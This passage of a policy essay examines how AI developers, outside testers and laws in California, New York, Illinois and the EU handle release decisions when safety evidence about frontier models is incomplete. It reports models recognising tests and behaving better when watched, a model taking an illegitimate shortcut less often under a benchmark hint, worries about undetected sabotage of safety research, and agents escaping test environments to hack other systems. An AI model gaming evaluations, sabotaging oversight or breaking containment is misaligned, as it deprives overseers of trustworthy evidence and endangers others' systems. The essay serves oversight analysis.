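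This worked because the duty was to produce a document, and Anthropic already knew how to write one. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 relies on experience with earlier models, on tests of the model's behavior, and on the claim that the model could not have undermined those tests. That last claim rests partly on the model not being very reliable at complex tasks, so Anthropic still had to make some judgment about how capable the model was. Anthropic prepared the report before the launch but published it on February 10, when customers were already using the model.

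Zvi Mowshowitz, in a review called *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but argued that its process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers by Opus 5.

By the time Anthropic assessed Opus 5, it had rewritten its policy to set a far higher threshold than replacing one junior employee. Anthropic found that Opus 5 falls short of the new threshold, but this leaves open whether Opus 4.6, or any model since, had reached the old one.

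Anthropic has also come to rely more on overall risk ratings. In an update on Claude Mythos Preview, it rated the risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for any earlier model. It repeated that rating for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Such a rating is easier to give than a judgment on whether a model has crossed a threshold, because "very low, but higher" can describe a wide range of models. For the same reason, outsiders can't easily tell what evidence would have led to a different release decision.

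### Outside testers with a few days

An outside tester has less reason than the developer to favor a launch, and could in principle settle a doubtful case. But the UK AI Security Institute had only three working days to test an early version of Opus 4.6. It placed the model in simulations of an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. It found none, but warned that a model might attempt sabotage extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

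A short test is likely to miss rare behavior. If a model sabotages one task in 10,000, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing it even once, while a company that runs a million tasks would see about 100 cases.

CAISI, the US government testing body, had one week to examine how much the model could help biology experts in a national security context. In its account of the test, Anthropic described what CAISI examined but gave no findings.

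Apollo Research received a version of the model on January 24 and another on January 26. In its preliminary tests, it saw no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo decided it could not learn much more without substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. In a summary it wrote with Anthropic, Apollo said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

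Apollo was right not to present unfinished work as a clean result, and Anthropic published Apollo's statement in full. But Anthropic released the model less than two weeks after Apollo first received it, so the missing assessment had the same effect on the launch as a favorable one would have. More time would probably have helped the UK institute, which had tested only a limited number of scenarios, but Apollo needed a different kind of test.

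### Models that suspect a test

The problem Apollo ran into is called evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognizes or suspects that it is being tested. Such a model might behave better in the test than in ordinary use, so a company could get good results on all of its tests and still know little about how the model will behave after release.

How often a model mentions being tested is not a reliable measure of how well it recognizes tests. The UK institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 was better at recognizing tests. When shown a real conversation and a simulated one and asked which was the test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Given a single simulated conversation, it recognized the test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. Apollo's impression of a model that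 talked about tests a great deal came from different scenarios, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the test.

Anthropic tried to estimate how much evaluation awareness affected its own results by suppressing the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that seemed to represent the idea of being in a test, and rerunning the tests. Its researchers concluded that this awareness had probably made the model look modestly better than it would be in real use, mainly by making it less willing to help with misuse. They estimated that a much less aware version would have behaved only slightly worse. This method is more informative than asking the model, but it depends on the researchers having found the right patterns.

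Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. So a model may fail a safety test because it has guessed wrongly what the testers want.

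A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that a more recent model responds to a weaker hint. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line partly reveals what the test is about. The experiment also covered only one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

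Chinese models also have this problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within a few months they had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts.

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the developer needs either more realistic tests or evidence from real use. OpenAI has started to directly track how models' behavior differs between tests and real use, but it can get the real-use data only after people start using the model.

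### Holding a model back

A company can also respond to doubt by restricting the model's release. Anthropic did this with the first Claude Mythos model and has kept part of that approach with Mythos 5, which it reserves for trusted partners. The company can then see how the model behaves in real use while relatively few people depend on it and it is still fairly easy to withdraw. But the company learns less about misuse, because partners chosen for their trustworthiness are unlikely to attempt it.

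In November 2026, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of all new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that the field needs to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely, although he still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. The pause is to last until Anthropic has improved its filters against misuse.

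Anthropic's pause is a default prohibition that it has imposed on itself for new models. None goes on general sale until Anthropic decides that its filters are good enough. Models it has already released, including Fable 5.2, stay on the market. Because Anthropic judges its own filters, it can end the pause whenever it likes.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company might extend this delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, which is better evidence of serious intent than the announcement. Investors did not punish the company for its caution. Its shares rose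 by about 7% that morning, though one day's trading is weak evidence of whether caution is profitable.

Keeping a model from the public does not address every danger that the tests leave open. The concern about automating AI research, for example, is mostly with what a model does inside the company that built it. Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. By comparison, the laboratory trial in biology took eight weeks, and its results came out about six months later.

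## What became of the deadlines that AI companies set themselves?

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to state at what point a model's risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Four more companies signed later.

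Eleven of the twenty published a finished framework by the summit or within a few weeks of it. Five of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had done so by the end of 2024, and most of the others did so in the last days before the summit. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft. The remaining eight, including Mistral AI and Samsung, were still not on METR's list of frameworks in December 2025. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, still put the number of companies with frameworks at twelve in early 2026. The commitments were voluntary, so a company that missed the date faced no penalty.

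xAI's draft appeared on February 10, 2025, the day the summit opened. It covered only future models that the company was not yet developing, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. May came and went without one. In July, xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, and it published the finished framework on August 20. It had therefore launched a frontier model after missing both the Paris deadline and the later one that it had set for itself.

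### Safety reports that came after the model

Companies have also released models before publishing the results of their safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card (Google's term for a system card). It called the release "experimental", said it had tested the model for safety, and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. Within days, anyone could use the model for free in Google's app. Google published a short card in mid-April, when it was calling the model a "preview", and added more detail later. The model became generally available in June.

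By its own rule, then, Google published the report early. That August, sixty British politicians accused it in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google denied. The dispute depends on what counts as a release. An "experimental" label would justify publishing later if it kept the model to a small group of testers, but here it delayed the report and did little to limit who could use the model.

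OpenAI released its deep research tool on February 2, 2025, and the tool's system card on February 25. At first, only subscribers paying $200 a month could use the tool, so the delay affected fewer people. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That may have been true, but OpenAI itself decided which models counted as frontier.

### How much the frameworks promise

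A company could meet the Paris deadline with a document that contained very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks on behalf of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. It scored each company on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave supporting quotations and reasons for each score.

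Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases like "may consider" to leave themselves free on big decisions such as pausing development.

These scores measure what companies have put in writing, so a careless company that promises a lot could outscore a careful one with a vague framework. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But when a promise is vague, outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept it.

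The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks, without clearly justifying the change. If a company doesn't publish a log of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders will struggle to tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

### Anthropic's testing schedule

Anthropic does publish such a log, which makes its history unusually easy to trace. Its first policy, from September 2023, required tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several shortfalls, including the round that finished three days late that year. Some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish a sixfold safety margin in effective computing power that the policy mentioned.

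Version 2.0 of the policy, published the same month, doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet say with confidence how large the margin should be. Both reasons are fair, but in both cases Anthropic had fallen short of a rule and responded by relaxing it.

The same revision was stricter in another way, because it required Anthropic to make a positive case that its models were far enough from the danger thresholds. Anthropic had previously relied on tests specified in advance.

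### The promise to define the next level

Anthropic's original policy was organized around AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was meant for the first models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe. In 2023, Anthropic did not yet know what ASL-4 should require, so it promised to define that level before reaching ASL-3.

People at Anthropic treated this as a serious promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and pointed to the commitment to develop conditions for halting after ASL-3 "by the time ASL-3 is reached".

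Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 2.1, on March 31, 2025. It explained that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.1 did part of the work the commitment required, adding a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs and splitting the threshold for AI research in two, but it left the safeguards for ASL-4 largely undefined.

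Less than two months later, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Under the original policy, it should have defined ASL-4 by about then. Arguably, the promise was still not due, because Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution and never decided that the model needed them. If so, a company could postpone its duty to prepare for the next level by not deciding whether its model requires the current one.

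Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 standard eight days before first applying it. Version 2.2 no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without its filters, and that a trick for defeating the filters was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees. That is plausible, but Anthropic changed the standard when it was about to have to meet it.

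As late as version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic now uses its AI Safety Levels only to describe safeguards it already has, and considers it "overly rigid" to list specific controls for future models. Security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model became a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic argued mainly that a developer that pauses alone may simply fall behind less careful ones.

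The rewrite also removed the threshold for AI that could replace a junior researcher. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed it. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write an argument about misalignment. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer promises this argument, although its new reports may contain some of the same analysis.

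### Public goals and Risk Reports

Version 3.0 replaced the old levels with two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals, many with target dates. Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments" and says it will publicly grade its own progress. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it is failing to reach it.

The early results are fairly good. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for getting around its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as much as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people to report such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on October 6, 2026, ahead of its target date of January 1, 2027. Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident of succeeding. Another goal, to launch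 some ambitious security research projects, was much easier to meet because it required only that the projects start.

The second document, the Risk Report, comes out every three to six months. In it, Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The report covers all publicly available models, as well as models used only inside the company that Anthropic has determined pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic published one in February 2026 and another in August, so the next is due by February 2027.

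A Risk Report does not have to accompany a new model. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, the timing depends on how Anthropic classifies the model:

| Situation | What Anthropic must publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| It releases a model it considers significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has analyzed publicly | An analysis of the new model's risks | At release |
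| It releases any other model | No separate risk analysis | The next Risk Report covers the model |
| It decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analyzed publicly | An analysis of that model's risks | Within 30 days of the decision |

For a major release, this is a real deadline. An "experimental" label would not obviously get around it, because the duty applies whenever Anthropic publicly deploys such a model. The rule for internal models is weaker. The 30 days begin when Anthropic decides that the model is riskier, which may be long after staff have started using it, and Anthropic has no deadline for deciding.

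Outside review can come even later. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the conclusions. It must also obtain one if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, although that review may be private. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it would like outside reviews to be complete before the board considers a report, but it does not yet require this.

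### A threshold reached in November 2026

Anthropic has revised its definition of the threshold for automated AI research twice since February and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw a private version, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward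 thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

METR published its review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5, about three months after the Risk Report. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check the review's reasoning very far. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers speed up.

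Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not relied on observations of its current models. The day before, it had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page at the time.

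Anthropic deserves some credit for deciding before the evidence was complete, because waiting for firm proof would probably have meant deciding too late. By the time benchmark results show that progress has doubled, the research that caused the doubling is already finished. Anthropic had also admitted in an earlier version of the prospectus that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

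But it is less clear what the decision requires. Anthropic needs an outside review only if the trust asks for one or a Risk Report covers a model over the threshold, and it has not said that any existing model is over it. The other measures planned for this stage are mostly Roadmap goals, such as keeping complete logs of AI development and having AI search them for signs of trouble. Under the policy that Anthropic replaced in February, crossing a similar threshold would probably have forced it to slow down or pause, because it did not have the security the policy required. Anthropic abandoned that commitment less than nine months before it declared the new threshold met.

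### Were the old promises worth keeping?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had been pushing for the change for about a year. He thinks a public promise works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 promise to make filters hard to defeat was one example. Keeping it required many departments to cooperate, and he believes Anthropic would not have got as far without the promise.

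ASL-4 security was different because Anthropic would have had to protect its models from government-backed thieves. The company's leaders thought models might need this protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in that time without halting or severely restricting AI development. Staff could try measures that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the deadline came late. Admitting that a model had crossed the threshold could have badly damaged the business, so he felt pressure to conclude that models were below it. He also worries that even the ASL-3 promise drew too much attention to the theft of model weights and too little to routine security.

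Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic should have waited to drop a promise until it constrained the company. He argues that dropping it at the last moment would have led other companies to conclude that such promises last only until they become inconvenient.

The critics reply that people had relied on the promises. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of Anthropic, recalls its employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. According to Mowshowitz, many people who worried about AI accepted Anthropic's continued development of powerful models because it had promised to stop under certain conditions. They cannot undo that acceptance now that the conditions are gone.

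Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Williams and Freund also trace an escape clause through its versions. In 2023, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. A careful reader could have known that the promise to pause was conditional, but Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and failed to correct it.

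The two sides disagree less than it might seem. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz thinks withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than quietly breaking it later. Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause. They became more positive after studying it more closely, particularly because they think the Roadmap and Risk Reports make the company more transparent.

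Karnofsky's argument is strong for ASL-4 security, which Anthropic had no realistic way of achieving in time. It is much weaker for the promise to define ASL-4, which Anthropic could have kept by publishing its best attempt in early 2025 and improving it later. By Karnofsky's own test, this was achievable, and doing it might have exposed the problem with the security requirement a year earlier.

Events since then have complicated the critics' case too. Mowshowitz predicted in April that Anthropic would keep releasing models almost regardless of which safeguards were available, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for a long time at serious cost. Anthropic's decision in November to hold back new models and delay training the next one partly tests that prediction, but it is too recent to settle it. No rule in Anthropic's policy appears to have required the pause,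 which suggests that a company can hold back without having promised to. But Anthropic's customers and critics had no way of knowing in advance that it would.

Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Williams and Freund argue that a company that believes this should push harder for regulation. In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits.

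## What do AI laws require when the evidence about a model is incomplete?

Some of what Amodei proposed is already law. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed rules for companies that develop frontier models. Under these laws, the developer decides whether a model is safe before the public can use it, and no official is required to. The laws differ mainly in what they let a developer do while it is still unsure.

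| Law | Who judges the model | On what evidence | What the developer may do while undecided | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The tests in its own framework | Release the model, unless its framework forbids this | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The tests in its own framework | The same as in California, once it has registered with the state | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
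| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer, with a yearly outside audit of whether it followed its framework | The tests in its own framework | The same as in California | Takes effect on January 1, 2027, but framework and audit duties start a year later |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The developer, though the European Commission can intervene | State-of-the-art tests, usually including outside ones | Hold back or restrict the model, if it has signed the Code | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

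### California: follow your own framework

The main duties in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

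The framework must describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, tests for them and uses the results in deciding whether to release a model. The legislature set no thresholds itself. A company can therefore comply with the law by publishing and following a framework that allows a release while a test is unfinished or its result is unclear.

By the day of release, the company must also publish a report, which can be a system card, that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. The rule would probably have prevented some of the delays of 2025. It applies whenever a company makes a model available for others to use, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could hardly have claimed that exception for its "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro, because anyone could use it.

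Halden, the hypothetical company that wants to launch on March 1, 2027, could still do so in California. It would have to disclose that its model broke into three of ten systems and that its outside testers were still testing. But it would not have to decide whether three was too many unless its own framework required it to.

SB 53 makes a company's framework binding, even a strict one. If a company has promised in its framework not to release a model until it has shown that the model is below a threshold, breaking that promise can cost it up to $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The act does not provide for court orders to take a model off the market, and the only injunctions it mentions are to protect whistleblowers.

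A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This appears to let a company drop a test that it can't finish in time, release the model and explain the change afterwards. Tyler Johnston, whose Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, has remarked on "how low the floor SB 53 sets". He told Nolan that a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

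There is a case for such a modest law. State officials have no better way to measure long-range autonomy than OpenAI does, and a legislature that wrote today's tests into a statute might soon have to replace them. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but these recommendations concern which models and companies the law covers, not how dangerous a model may be.

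### New York: the ban that did not survive

New York's legislature originally went further by passing a RAISE Act in 2025 that prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the legislature agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

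On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed amendments that replaced most of the act with language from California's law. They removed the ban on unreasonable risk and a requirement for annual outside audits, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, had given March 19 as the original act's effective date, so the ban may technically have been in force for eight days.

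Hochul had a point about the original act's lack of specificity. The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, but it did not define what makes a risk unreasonable, as Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* noted.

The ban might not have stopped the release of a model whose safety was undecided, either. To enforce it, the state would presumably have had to show that the release created an unreasonable risk, which is difficult if nobody knows what the model can do. The ban would then have amounted to default permission. A court might instead have ruled that releasing a model without knowing whether it is dangerous is itself unreasonable, which would have been close to default prohibition. The amendments removed the ban before any court could consider the question.

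New York still has one default prohibition. Under its amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but doesn't cover the safety of any model. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

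The act requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The developer therefore can't postpone the report by declining to reach a conclusion. But the act has no comparable rule that forces a decision about a model before its release.

New York is still building the staff to enforce the RAISE Act. Its new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI laws. By then the oversight office had opened registration for developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to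 Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office can write rules to implement the act, but the additional requirements it mentions concern reporting and publication. Requiring an official finding that a model is safe would probably take a new law.

### Illinois: an audit of the promises

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The maximum fines are the same as in New York. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't apply to large developers until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

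*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the auditors will check whether a company has complied with its own standards. This could help in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because someone outside the company would have to work out what its framework required. But a company that released a model on unclear evidence would pass the audit if its framework allowed it to. The audit could also come months after the release, when the company may have replaced the model.

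Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because developers release the same models across the country. Congress could still override them, as the White House has urged.

### The EU: decide before release

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The act does not specify what to do when an assessment is inconclusive.

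The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing it is voluntary, and companies may comply with the act by other means. Meta declined to sign. For companies that do sign, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code sets out the following process:

1. The company writes a framework with risk tiers, which work like capability thresholds, and explains how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable.
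2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation of people.
3. It tests the model with state-of-the-art methods and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin.
5. It goes ahead only if it has decided that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

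A signatory must complete this process before putting a model on the market. It must also finalize its framework at least two weeks earlier, so Halden would need to finish its own by February 15.

The risk tiers have to be measurable. A signatory can use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks that every assessment must include. Loss of control is one of those four, so it is hard for a signatory to treat it as a research topic with no threshold. OpenAI's "exploratory" tiers for loss of control are not tied to a particular test, so they seem to fall short of this standard.

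Measurable tiers are possible for some dangers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests one for cyberattacks, which a model reaches when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. But METR acknowledges that its example does not always explain how to measure a tier. The Code can require a company to have a measure, but if the science is immature, the company may have to choose a poor one.

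### When the company cannot decide

Signatories may develop, use or sell a model only if they have "determined" its risks to be acceptable, so an inconclusive assessment is not enough. A signatory in doubt must take whatever measures are necessary to make the risks acceptable. It can keep the model off the market, restrict who may use it or add safeguards, and then assess the risks again. If the model is already on sale, the signatory may have to withdraw it.

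The safety margin also has to account for uncertainty. The Code mentions three kinds: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may not have shown its full ability, and people may find ways around the safeguards. If Halden's testers suspected that better tools would let the model break into five systems, Halden could not simply compare the model's score of three with the threshold.

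These rules leave the company considerable discretion. The margin must be "appropriate", but the Code sets no minimum size, and the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Halden could end its deferral by recording a favorable decision based on little evidence. But it would have to defend that decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Its report would need a detailed justification, all the relevant test results, at least five random samples from each test and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. California requires only summaries, but it makes them public.

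A signatory must normally bring in outside evaluators too. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. A shortage of evaluators therefore does not by itself stop a release, though the signatory must justify using the second exception.

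The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". The only consequence it spells out is that companies should consider trends in adoption and research when they identify risks, so the principle has much less effect on undecided cases than the requirement to decide before proceeding.

A company must normally send its report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, but it may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risks that the AI Office should know about. If Halden launched on March 1 with the extension, its full report would be due by March 22. It would still have to make its decision before launch, and could use the extra time only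 to write up the tests.

The Code is less strict about timing once a model is on sale. If new evidence undermines a company's justification, it should update its report within "a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. A doubt that would have blocked a release could therefore remain unresolved for some time if it arises just afterwards.

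### Enforcement and older models

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €500 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, many times the maximum for a single violation in California.

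But the Commission has no duty to reach its own verdict on a model, and no deadline for doing so. A company that has approved a model can keep selling it until the Commission intervenes. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned in 2025 that the AI Office was short of staff. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the software company LatticeFlow AI notes. These include GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, listed as examples of models with systemic risk.

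Companies can defend the extra time because testing old models would take staff away from newer and more dangerous ones. Many of the old models will probably be withdrawn before the deadline without ever being fully assessed. This matters less if their replacements have been fully assessed. US law likewise exempted many industrial chemicals because they were already on sale, but chemicals stay in use for much longer than AI models.

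The Commission's guidelines, as quoted by METR, treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, before or after release, as one model. A company that kept improving a model from early 2025 might therefore argue that the latest version also has until 2027 to comply. If the Commission accepted that argument, the extra time meant for old products would also cover some new abilities.

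### Does the law cover tests inside the company?

The first major test of the EU's powers may concern unreleased models. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a December 4 Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

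The lawyers' argument has support in the text. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test that reaches another company's systems arguably counts as real-world testing, even if nobody intended it to. The Commission's guidelines also treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle and require risk assessment "throughout its entire lifecycle". That requirement would make little sense if the duties began only at release.

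The exemption may also apply to only some models. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI would find it harder to claim it for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, than for the unreleased research model.

If the lawyers are right, a company could use a powerful model in its own research for months without having to give the EU any decision about the model's safety. California and New York do require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the company chooses in California and the regulator has to agree to in New York. Neither state requires the company to finish an assessment before it starts using the model.

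### Postponing the duty itself

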